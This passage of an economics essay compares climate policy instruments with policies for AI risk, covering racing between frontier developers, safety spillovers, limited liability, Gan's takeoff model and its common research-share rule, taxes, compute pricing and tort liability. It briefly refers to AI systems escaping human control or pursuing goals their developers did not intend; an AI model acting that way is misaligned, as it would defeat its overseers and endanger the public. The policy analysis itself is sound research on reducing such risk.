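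The ratio also falls to 1.9 if the government has only one instrument until 2050 and both after that. This may be the more realistic comparison for a government that cannot pass a carbon tax today but expects to be able to later. Subsidies alone even perform better under many combinations of assumptions. By 2050 they would have advanced clean technology, and most of the damage from emitting too much would still be to come.

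Subsidies can fail if clean and dirty energy are poor substitutes. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how strongly buyers respond when one of two goods becomes relatively cheaper. If it is 3, a 1% fall in the relative price of clean energy raises the ratio of clean to dirty energy use by about 3%. In Wiskich's model, subsidies alone can eventually stop the growth of dirty energy without slowing economic growth only if the elasticity is above 1.5. Below that, cheaper clean energy makes the economy grow, and the larger economy burns more fossil fuel. The government could then stop the growth of dirty energy only by moving so many researchers into clean energy that the rest of the economy grew more slowly. Most estimates of the elasticity lie between 0.5 and 3. A sufficiently high carbon tax works at any elasticity.

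### Are there only two market failures?

Stavins's rule simplifies his own view. In the same essay he called the spillover from research the most important of several "other market failures" that weaken the effect of a carbon price. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins also discussed problems with information and with the adoption of new technology. The models, too, use more than two instruments. Grimaud and colleagues needed three because they had two fields of research. *Climate change mitigation options and directed technical change* (Grimaud, Lafforgue and Magné, 2011) added a fourth, a subsidy for research on capturing and storing carbon. Wiskich counted the spillovers in clean and dirty research as a single failure but added another, the high prices that firms charge for patented machines. He corrected it with a subsidy for using the machines.

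Other economists have made the case for a longer list. Twomey (2012), in *Rationales for Additional Climate Policy Instruments under a Carbon Price*, reviewed reasons for adding further policies once a carbon price exists. Stiglitz (2019), in *Addressing climate change through price and non-price interventions*, argued for combining a carbon price with other measures such as regulation, partly because governments cannot fully compensate the people whom a high carbon price would hurt. Four candidates come up often:

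- *Learning by doing*. A factory finds cheaper ways to make batteries as it makes more of them, and its competitors copy them. Each battery therefore benefits other firms in a way that a subsidy for laboratories doesn't reward.
- *Networks*. Drivers will not buy electric cars until there are enough charging stations, and nobody wants to build charging stations until there are enough electric cars.
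- *Finance*. Banks find it hard to judge a new kind of power plant, so they may refuse to lend to a good project.
- *Information*. Tenants cannot easily tell how well insulated a flat is, so a landlord who insulates it may be unable to charge more rent.

A failure on this list justifies another instrument only if the existing instruments do not correct the distortion it causes. Suppose a flat would cost €3,000 to insulate, and the insulation would save €4,000 in heating bills, which include a carbon tax equal to the harm from the fuel. If tenants can't tell how well the flat is insulated, they won't pay extra rent for it, so the landlord can't recover the €3,000 and doesn't insulate. Raising the carbon tax would increase the tenants' bills without giving the landlord a reason to insulate. A reliable energy certificate would correct this by showing tenants what the insulation is worth, so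 that they would pay enough extra rent to cover its cost.

The family next door owns an identical flat and knows exactly what insulation would save. But the building work would mean weeks of noise and dust, which the family would pay €1,500 to avoid. The full cost is €4,500, so the family is right not to insulate. An official who sees only the walls and the heating bills cannot tell the two flats apart. If the official offers a subsidy of €600, the family will accept it and society will lose €500.

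The same test shortens the rest of the list. A battery maker that keeps its production methods secret already has reason to expand in order to learn, so only the learning that competitors pick up creates a wedge. The size of this wedge also matters. Popp cited early studies suggesting that research had contributed more than learning by doing to lower energy costs, though he described the evidence as limited. A bank's refusal to lend for a risky power plant may be a correct judgment of the risk rather than a market failure. Some failures can also share an instrument. If competitors learn something from each electric car sold, and each sale also makes charging stations more worthwhile to build, a single subsidy on car sales can reward both effects, just as one coal tax can sometimes cover two harms.

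Matching instruments to market failures can also require more than one research subsidy, because other firms learn far more from some inventions than from others. Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen (2014), in *Knowledge spillovers from clean and dirty technologies*, compared patents in energy production and transport and found that later patents cite clean inventions more often than dirty ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of learning, but this difference means that a single subsidy rate would be too low for some inventions and too high for others. Closing every gap between an invention's private and social value would take a separate rate for each invention, and no government knows enough to set them. Governments have to settle for a second-best outcome, with rates for a few broad categories.

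Whether the second instrument has to be a climate policy also depends on how spillovers differ between kinds of research. If all research had the same spillovers, the natural remedy would be a general research subsidy, and the carbon tax could be the only instrument aimed specifically at the climate. According to Popp, Stephen Schneider and Lawrence Goulder found in 1997 that policies work better when they address spillovers from all research rather than from energy research alone. A subsidy for clean energy alone can draw scientists away from medicine or computing, where their work may be just as valuable to others.

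Supporters of a special subsidy for clean research therefore need a further argument. One is that clean research may have larger spillovers. Popp accepted that this would justify large increases in energy research, and his subsidies alone did almost as well as the tax under that assumption. Another is that dirty technology has a head start, as it does in the model by Acemoglu and his co-authors. Patents in that model last only a few years, so scientists ignore most of the benefit that their work brings to later researchers. This benefit is largest in a field that is about to grow. Longer patents would let scientists keep more of it, and Wiskich notes that Greaker and Heggedal (2012) found a smaller role for subsidies when patents last longer.

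## Which market failures may lie behind AI risk?

Most climate economists accept the same two market failures, but economists who study AI risk are still compiling their list. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do both *capability research*, which makes the systems more powerful, and *safety research*, which makes them less likely to cause harm. That harm could range from a chatbot's bad advice to a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI altogether.

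Five main factors might lead these developers to take more risk than is good for society: risk that falls on others, a contest to be first, spillovers from safety research, optimistic beliefs and limited liability. Each can distort one or more of a developer's decisions about how fast to push capability research, how much effort to put into safety, whether to share its safety findings, and when to release a new system.

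### Risk that falls on others

A developer that moves faster may make a catastrophe more likely for everyone, but it has reason to count only the added risk to itself. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls the added risk to others the *hazard externality*. In Gan's model, several developers run separate research programmes, and a catastrophe caused by any one programme destroys the value of all of them.

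Suppose three developers are each worth €300 billion, and one of them can finish its next system a month early by accepting an extra 1% chance of catastrophe. Its own expected loss is €3 billion, so it will go ahead if the month is worth €5 billion. But its two rivals together face an expected loss of €6 billion, so someone who owned all three companies would refuse. A government would also count what everyone else stands to lose, which could be far more. Gan's model leaves out these wider losses because it compares competing developers with developers who act together in their own interest. It also leaves out what customers gain from having better AI sooner, which is an argument for speed.

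Going faster does not necessarily add risk. In the model, training a stronger system is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties, and a powerful system remains dangerous for as long as it is in use. Safety research reduces both dangers, but it takes time. A developer that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but spends more months at that level. With Gan's numbers, if safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only add months of danger, and a fast developer would benefit the others. The case for going slower therefore depends on how much people would learn in the extra time.

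Nobody has measured the hazard externality. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed in the main case and 25% in the alternative case. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative.

Developers acknowledge that outsiders are at risk. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus for selling shares to the public warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The prospectus cites recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what can go wrong when AI systems act on their own. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against lawsuits from investors, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is.

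### The contest to be first

Developers are in a *contest* if most of the prize goes to whoever arrives first. A head start then helps a developer mainly at its rivals' expense. If they all speed up by a month, nobody's chances improve, but each still has a reason to speed up, just as each fishing crew has a reason to catch more even though together they deplete the stock.

In Gan's model, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. A developer a year ahead of both its rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level. Gan did not observe this advantage in any market, but assumed that competing developers put half of their computing power into capability research and calculated how strong the contest would have to be to make them do so. The model's split of the blame between the contest and the hazard externality depends on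 the same assumption.

There is some direct evidence of rivalry. Anthropic said in a draft of its prospectus that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Competition therefore seems to affect when companies release models as well as how fast they do research. The blogger thezvi, commenting on the public version in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does. The blogger also reads the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to help build better AI.

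Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* quotes Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has often talked to the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He says all three are very competitive and each wants to get there first. He thinks any one of them could slow the others by slowing down, so they may be creating some of the pressure themselves.

This evidence is about motives. Measuring the contest would require finding out how much business a month's lead wins. Gan's model holds safety effort fixed, so it doesn't show whether the contest also reduces that effort. However, Gan cites a 2016 paper by Armstrong and co-authors, which showed how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

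### Is AI safety a public good?

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets may provide too little AI safety because a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but gets only part of the benefit. Each company or country is therefore tempted to let the others pay, like the house owners behind the sea dike.

Whether AI safety is a public good depends on what the term means. A low risk of catastrophe is a pure public good. Safety knowledge, such as a method for working out what an AI system is doing internally, comes close. Any number of developers can use it at once. Its discoverer can keep it secret for a while, but Blomquist and colleagues expect it to spread because AI researchers have usually published their work openly. The computing power, money and skilled people that safety research needs are ordinary private goods.

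Much safety work is also specific to one product. If a travel agency trains its booking chatbot not to give legal advice about cancellations, no other chatbot becomes safer, so there is no knowledge spillover. If mistakes harm only the agency and its customers, there may be no market failure at all. But a developer that protects its most powerful system against theft may reduce everyone's risk without teaching anyone anything. It may do too little of this because of the hazard externality.

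When safety research produces general knowledge, the developer has to decide whether to share it. Keeping a finding secret limits the spillover, but other developers must then repeat the work or do without it. Spillovers can therefore lead to too little general safety research, too little sharing, or both.

Competition makes developers even more reluctant to share findings, but a developer still gains from making a rival safer if a catastrophe at the rival's laboratory would destroy the developer too. It has much less reason to share a finding that would also make the rival's systems more powerful.

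Blomquist and colleagues call this overlap the "safety-capability paradox". They think developers can clearly separate monitoring tools, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms from capability research. They see work on reliability, supervision of very capable systems, and *alignment* (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intended) as much more closely connected to capability research.

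The size of the shortfall also depends on how individual efforts combine. Blomquist and colleagues describe three possibilities:

- If one breakthrough is enough and everyone can then use it, a single rich country or company may have enough at stake to pay for it alone.
- If safety is only as good as the least careful developer, a breakthrough elsewhere does not help until that developer applies it.
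- If safety depends on the sum of many contributions, such as work on common standards, everyone is tempted to contribute less.

They also see dangers in the public-good argument. Companies that have to share their safety advances might invest less in them. Describing safety as everyone's responsibility could also let the few companies and countries that create most of the risk avoid responsibility for it. Their report is theoretical and does not estimate how much safety research is missing.

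### What developers spend and what they publish

The best recent figure on spending comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic considers both figures conservative because, when computing power helped safety and capability equally, it counted that as capability work. It also notes that some safety research relies more on people than on computers (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*).

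The draft prospectus did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, safety spending would be about $360 million. This is a rough guess, since it applies one week's share to six months of spending, some of which was not for research.

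Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites two higher targets. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to aligning AI systems far more capable than people. In 2024 Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These figures cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%, because all three are shares of different things. Even a fair comparison would not prove that developers do too little safety research, because nobody knows what share would be best for society.

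There is better evidence that other people use what developers publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared research on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, by five large companies and six American universities from 2020 to March 2025. The companies' papers received far more citations on average, and their lead in total citations was even larger for research on safety and reliability. As with patents for clean technology, citations are a rough sign that knowledge reaches others, but they don't measure findings that companies don't publish. Anthropic's three new measurements cover how much of its research AI does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it uses its computing power, but not how much of its safety research it publishes.

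There is therefore more evidence for spillovers from safety research than for the other candidates, but the size of these spillovers is unknown. For research in general, economists can compare the return to society with the return to the investor, as in the studies that Popp cited. These figures on computing power and citations don't allow that comparison for AI safety.

### Optimistic beliefs

A developer that underestimates the danger will take too much risk even if it would bear all the harm itself. If several developers make honest but imperfect estimates of the same risk, those with the lowest estimates have the least reason to hold back, so the fastest developers are likely to be the ones that underestimate it most. The same error can lead them to do too little safety work and release systems too early.

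According to Irving, the heads of the three companies each believe that AI is safest if they develop it first. They can't all be right, so at least two of them overrate the safety of their own leadership. They could still be judging the total danger of the race correctly, and Irving adds that all three agree they are risking the destruction of the world. Thezvi thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger.

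Nobody knows the true risk, so nobody can show that developers are too optimistic, and a worried official might be the one who is mistaken. Developers' beliefs are also hard for a government to observe, yet they matter for the choice of instrument. Gan's paper on computing power cites a 2023 result by Guerreiro and co-authors that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk.

### Harm that no firm could pay for

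Courts could in principle correct the hazard externality by making developers pay for the harm they cause. But *limited liability* means that a company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth.

Suppose releasing a new system brings a 1% chance of $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, its owners can lose at most that amount, however much harm the company does, so their expected loss is only $10 billion. The developer will refuse to spend $20 billion on a precaution that would remove the whole risk, although it would spare society five times that amount in expected harm.

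The most a company could pay victims may be much less than its market value, since most of that value depends on future profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out. Anthropic's estimated value was $965 billion in May 2026, according to The Indian Express, while thezvi puts its cash on hand at $131 billion. The company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so its suppliers might compete with the victims for whatever money was left.

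These sums show that the limit exists, but whether it affects developers' decisions is debatable. The closest thing to it in a formal model is Gan's assumption that developers lose everything they have in a catastrophe, but no more than that. Limited liability is more a limit on one policy instrument than a separate externality, like the constraint that housing budgets could not fall below zero. If the law does not make developers pay for harm to outsiders at all, the limit makes no difference, and all of that harm remains an externality.

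### Do customers already pay for safety?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that businesses want AI models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, customers already reward developers for at least some safety work.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses how such rewards would work. In this model, one provider sells access to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to several competing firms. The language model cuts the firms' costs but sometimes causes accidents that damage their reputation or lead to fines. The provider first decides how many examples to collect for safety training. Each firm then negotiates its access fee, decides whether to add examples of its own, and competes for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

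*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

where *n* is the number of examples from the provider and *k* the number from the firm. The constant *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training, and *b* measures how much poor training costs. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's examples suit the firm's task. If it is 0.5, then 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the firm's own. The exponent β measures how quickly more examples reduce accidents.

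Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer firm has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry. Gan's developers also compete for business, but they do it by being early. The effect of rivalry on AI safety therefore depends on whether firms win business by being safer or by being earlier. Even in Tsoy's model, more competition does not always increase safety, because it also reduces the profits that pay for safety.

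The provider, on the other hand, may invest too little, because it receives only part of what its safety work is worth to the firms. If it charges a subscription and gets half of the gain, and ρ is 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the examples that would maximise the industry's profit. The firms would pay for the rest if they acted together, but each negotiates alone. Their products may be no less safe, because firms that add their own examples will make up the difference, at a higher cost.

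Tsoy also compares several policies:

| Policy | Effect on the safety of the firms' products | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the firms' products | Improves it if the standard is stricter than what firms already do | Firms may stop using AI |
| Audits that enforce a minimum for the provider's model | Improve it only if the minimum is stricter than the level firms would reach anyway | The provider may leave the market |
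| Higher fines for accidents | Improve it | Lower profits may slow the use of AI |
| Subsidy for the firms' safety work | Improves it if firms are adding their own examples | Costs public money |
| Subsidy for the provider's safety work | Improves it if firms are not adding their own examples | Costs public money |

Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider charges the firms for it. These results are theoretical and assume that the government can enforce its rules perfectly.

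Tsoy's model also explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. A travel agency will pay to avoid accidents that embarrass it, but it has little reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger design a biological weapon. Customers may therefore pay for enough safety against everyday mistakes and far too little against catastrophes. Amodei would reply that the control that businesses want is also needed to avoid disaster. That could be true of some safety work, but his company's draft prospectus described the returns on its safety investments as unclear.

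### Which failures share a margin?

The table shows which way each candidate would push a developer's decisions, compared with what is best for society. A dash means there is no clear direct effect.

| Failure | Speed of capability research | Safety effort | Sharing of safety findings | Release | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard externality | too fast | too little | too little | too early | Argued; developers acknowledge the risk |
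| Contest | too fast | too little | too little if rivals would catch up | too early | Testimony and company filings; size assumed |
| Safety spillovers | – | too little general research | too little | – | Citations show that others use the research; size unknown |
| Optimistic beliefs | too fast | too little | – | too early | Testimony only |
| Limited liability | too fast | too little | – | too early | Limit known; effect on decisions argued |

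Four of the five candidates push speed in the same direction, so they contribute to a single wedge, like the carbon and soot from burning coal when neither can be filtered out. The wedge is smaller because customers benefit from faster progress and because capability research has knowledge spillovers, which by themselves would lead developers to do too little of it. Whether developers are going too fast overall therefore depends on how large the risk is.

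The same four candidates distort release, but release is a separate margin because a developer can finish a system and not sell it. In Gan's model the danger begins during training, so delaying release would not remove it. Sharing safety findings is also a separate margin, since a developer can slow down and still keep its findings secret.

Speed and safety effort are harder to separate. Gan's paper on computing power divides a developer's computers among customers, capability research and safety research. If the customers' share is fixed, the developer can raise the safety share only by cutting the capability share, so the two are no more independent than 97% employment and 3% unemployment. If the customers' share can change, the developer can move computing power from customers to safety research without slowing capability research.

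## Could a single instrument correct the failures behind AI risk?

Most of the failures that may cause AI risk push developers to go too fast, so one instrument that slowed every developer might correct several failures at once. Gan makes a detailed case for this using a model in which two separate failures drive a race, but one rule that binds every developer cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%. Other economists and lawyers would rather put a price on risk through taxes, legal liability or compulsory insurance.

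### How the racing model works

Gan follows three developers through a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research gets a fixed 5% of each developer's computing power. Each developer chooses a constant share for capability research, and customers get the rest.

Each developer's computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the amount that goes into capability research only doubles the speed of progress, but AI also helps with the research, so by the end of the period the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. If developers put half of their computing power into capability research, the takeoff takes 18 months, and the second half of the progress happens in the last three months.

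Gan measures danger as a *hazard*, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. *State hazard* comes from systems in use and builds up month by month. *Step hazard* comes from training stronger systems and builds up with each gain in capability. They contribute equally at full speed. One year of safety research at the 5% share cuts both by 64% at every later level of capability.

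If there is no catastrophe, each developer keeps its business, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as that business. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning. Developers also prefer to be paid sooner, and a month's delay reduces the value to them of whatever they receive by 0.25%.

Suppose all three developers are going at full speed and one considers taking a month longer. The lower hazard would raise its expected payoff by 2.75%, but receiving the payoff later would reduce it by 0.25%, and the greater chance of a rival winning the prize would reduce it by another 2.5%. The gain equals the loss, so the developer has no reason to slow down. If all three took a month longer, the lower hazard would raise each developer's expected payoff by three times as much, about 8.3%. Their chances of winning the prize would not change, so the delay would reduce each developer's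 expected payoff by only 0.25%.

### One rule for two failures

Gan's *common rule* sets the same research share for every developer, at the level that is best for them as a group. It slows them down until one more month of delay would bring a gain of only 0.25%. The research share is then 0.06%, and the takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18. A share this small does not halt research, because computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in those 69 months. By the end, 0.06% of it is more than all the computing power the developers had at the start.

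The common rule removes the effects of both the contest and the hazard externality. Gan also removed them one at a time:

| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both failures present | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Hazard externality removed | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Contest removed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Without the contest, a developer gives up only 0.25% by delaying a month, but it still counts only a third of the benefit, so it stops slowing down when the full benefit falls to 0.75%. Without the hazard externality, it counts the full benefit but still gives up 2.75%, mostly because delaying lowers its chance of winning the prize.

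The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which failure is removed first. The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The contest accounts for 63 of those points (91%) if it is removed first, but only 27 (39%) if the hazard externality is removed first. The two failures make each other worse, because a developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to every private reason for speed, including the prize. This shared effect is attributed to whichever failure is removed first. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

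A government that sets the research share does not need to know how much each failure contributes to the distortion. Both failures distort the same decision, so one instrument is enough by the test of decision margins. The government still has to know the right share, but it would need to know this even if there were only one failure.

The rule has to bind every developer. If only one developer cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is 57%. This reduces the risk by only 27% as much as the common rule does. A voluntary agreement would not hold, since each developer would gain by speeding up while the others kept to it. Gan notes that an agreement among competitors could also raise questions under competition law.

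A weaker rule helps less. If the government can delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7% and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

### Publishing every finding

Gan finds that open source could replace the common rule if every developer published each capability finding immediately. All developers would then have the same technology, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too, because a developer could finish a month earlier only by bringing the whole industry forward by a month, and it would face all of the extra hazard. Each developer would then want the industry to go at the same slow pace as under the common rule.

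Knowledge spillovers are a market failure in climate policy because they weaken the reward for research. In Gan's model, complete spillovers of capability research are useful for the same reason. In practice, developers release work after a delay and keep some of it private, so part of the contest between them would return. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also gain access to published findings. It doesn't cover the misuse of published systems either, because Gan treats the danger as AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

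### Rules on safety effort

A government could require more safety research instead of regulating speed. Gan tested this option by raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%. The table shows the chance of catastrophe with and without the common rule.

| Safety share | Developers choose their own speed | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Using both rules lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 71 percentage points. The common rule alone achieves 98% of that reduction, and the safety rule alone achieves 30%. The safety rule does less partly because it makes speed less dangerous, so developers go faster, raising their research share from 50% to 75%.

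The result also depends on Gan's assumptions about how people learn to make AI safe. At the 5% share, half of the learning needs no computing power of its own, only time. Raising the share to 25% makes learning about 1.6 times as fast, whereas the common rule gives developers almost four times as long to learn. If safety knowledge depended more on computing power and less on time, a safety rule would do better. The model also exaggerates how far developers would speed up. With 75% of their computing power in capability research and 25% in safety, they have nothing left for customers, but Gan does not count the revenue they would lose.

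Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the American president signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

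In the model, such an accord does not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from speeding up. The accord could still reduce risk if its audits led companies to do more safety research, as in the case with the 25% share, or if it made that research more productive. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the same speed of development. But developers would go faster, so it would fall only to 66%. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory, but developers would still speed up in response to more productive research. The model cannot show how well the audits would work.

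### How far to trust the model

Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not a forecast. The 75%, the 18 months and the estimate that strict safety rules would cut the risk to 40% are all judgments from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan inferred how productive safety research is from the 40% estimate. Gan also chose the strength of the contest to fit an assumed research share of 50%, so the model cannot be evidence that the contest is strong.

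The calculation fails if the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes developers choose a 50% share. It also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because the hazard externality and impatience alone then push developers past 50%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%. Those estimates are not limited to a full-speed takeoff, so the comparable figure for the model should be higher. Even so, they suggest that the contest may matter less than in the main case.

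The benefit of the common rule is less sensitive to the model's assumptions than the split between the failures is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the rule reduces it to 3.8%. When Gan varied the productivity of safety research from three quarters to twice its main value, the chance under the rule stayed between 3.5% and 7.4%. But these results depend on the assumptions that waiting brings safety knowledge and that the danger ends once the takeoff is complete.

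Gan also considers only the developers, so the rule is best for them but not necessarily for everyone else. A government could account for outsiders' losses and customers' gains by choosing a different research share, without another instrument. Enforcement is harder, because a developer that secretly breaks the rule gains a head start if everyone else obeys it.

### A tax on expected harm

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Joshua Gans, a different economist from Gan, presents a model in which a tax can correct two decisions at once. The model has two rival versions of a technology such as AI, either of which may turn out to harm other people. Businesses choose which version to use, and scientists choose which to improve. Both decisions are distorted because neither group considers the harm.

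Gans proved that a tax on suppliers, set in advance at the expected harm, can correct both how much businesses use AI and which versions scientists improve. Businesses use less of the more harmful version, so scientists have less reason to improve it. The government therefore does not need a separate policy for the direction of research. Similarly, a single tax on exhaust fumes can affect both driving and the choice of engine.

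The proof has three important conditions. First, the tax has to vary between industries, because the harm does. Second, the government has to tax suspected harm as well as proven harm, even for a version that nobody has used yet. Third, nothing else can distort the scientists' choices. In general, too many scientists crowd into the leading version, because each ignores how joining it affects the others' chances. Gans chose a formula for research success that removes this problem. Without that formula, the tax would leave this distortion uncorrected.

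Taxing suspected harm may be politically difficult, so Gans also compared policies for a government that can act only on proven harm. Suppose each use of one version does €15 of harm and is worth €10 to the user, and one more research success would raise that value to €20. A €15 tax stops people using today's version but leaves scientists a reason to develop the better one, which would be worth €5 more than the harm it does. A ban on use removes that reason. A ban on research is worse still, since people can go on using today's version.

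Making users pay for harm after it happens does at least as well as the tax, because they also have to consider harm that nobody has proved. Suppose the rival version has a 20% chance of doing the same €15 of harm. Its users pay no tax, but they expect to pay €3 in damages. If they can pay at most the €10 that the technology is worth to them, they expect to pay €2, which is too little but closer to €3 than the zero they pay under the tax.

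This ranking depends on the harm being moderate. If each use did €25 of harm, even the improved version would do more harm than good, and Gans accepts that this strengthens the case for a ban. The government in his model also learns whether a technology is harmful mainly by watching people use it, so it would learn too late if the first sign of harm were a catastrophe.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to share its costs and gains more fairly, and to pay for oversight. One tax rate cannot generally achieve all three. A rate equal to the harm might raise more or less money than oversight requires, and who receives the money is a separate choice. A tax whose revenue pays for safety research combines two instruments, the tax and the research budget.

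Faivre and Cen want to match taxes to particular harms and use them alongside other rules, rather than rely on one tax. A tax on the electricity that a data centre uses, for example, would encourage it to save electricity, while a tax on the capacity it reserves would encourage steadier demand. Taxes are practical because governments already have offices that collect and audit them. In the United States, Congress can also pass major tax laws with a simple majority, which is not enough for many other laws. But companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes, and AI is hard to separate from other uses of the same computers. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that developers' private beliefs about the risk are a further obstacle.

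### Does dearer computing power make AI safer?

A tax on computing power might seem a natural way to slow developers down, but they also need computing power for safety research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out when a higher price would help. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance gives a developer a better chance of winning a prize. Its performance *p* and its odds *s* of avoiding a disaster are

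*p* = *By*^β

*s* = *Ax*^α/*p*^θ

where *y* is the computing power it spends on performance and *x* the amount it spends on safety. The constants *A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of work are. The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more computing power. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves.

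If a developer multiplies both *x* and *y* by the same number *c*, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of *c*^(α − θβ). Buying less computing power therefore improves safety only if θβ is greater than α. Jensen and colleagues found that when developers are identical, a higher price for computing power makes a disaster less likely if and only if the same condition holds (θ > α/β).

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer has odds of 4 to 1 of avoiding a disaster, which is an 80% chance. A tax leads it to cut both uses of computing power to a quarter of their original levels. If θ is 2, the odds double to 8 to 1 and the chance rises to 89%. The developer does less safety work, but its weaker system is so much easier to control that the risk of disaster still falls. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall to 2.8 to 1 and the chance falls to 74%, because the loss of safety work matters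 more.

The same tax can therefore make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on three exponents. Jensen and colleagues did not prove their condition, but they checked it by solving the model for many values. They noted far less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does. A government that taxed all computing power would not know whether safety would rise or fall.

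If the government can charge developers different prices, a large enough subsidy to one of them makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. The others can no longer compete, so the winner can concentrate on safety. This is consistent with Gan's formula, in which a developer without rivals would choose the same pace as under the common rule. But a small subsidy can make things worse, because it may increase spending on performance without ending the race. Jensen and colleagues found that supporting a slightly more cautious developer often reduces safety, although supporting a much more cautious one typically increases it. The result for large subsidies assumes that developers value performance only because it helps them win.

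Jensen and colleagues let each developer choose only once, so slowing down cannot give anyone longer to learn, but later models of the race include time. In Gan's model, a lower research share gives developers more months for safety work, which favours a limit on capability research over a tax on all computing power. Gan also describes a 2026 paper by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. The firms race for ever when the risk is low but not when it is high, and they find it harder to hold back if they can hide their capabilities. Another 2026 paper, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, shows that dividing a fixed amount of resources among more developers leads them to devote a larger share of it to speed.

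### Liability for harm that no company can pay for

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, thinks liability should be the main instrument. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he responded to three authors who wanted courts to fill gaps until the government had proper regulations. He argued that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, added in comments published in 2025 that liability grows with the risk, whereas costly rules set in advance need early agreement on how large the risk is.

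Weil would start with *strict liability*, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. That removes the need to prove carelessness, but limited liability remains a problem because, as he explained in Noema, a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care whether the disaster gets worse.

His solution is to collect the money earlier through *punitive damages*, which a court adds to compensation for the actual harm. After a smaller accident, the developer would also pay for the much greater harm it had risked.

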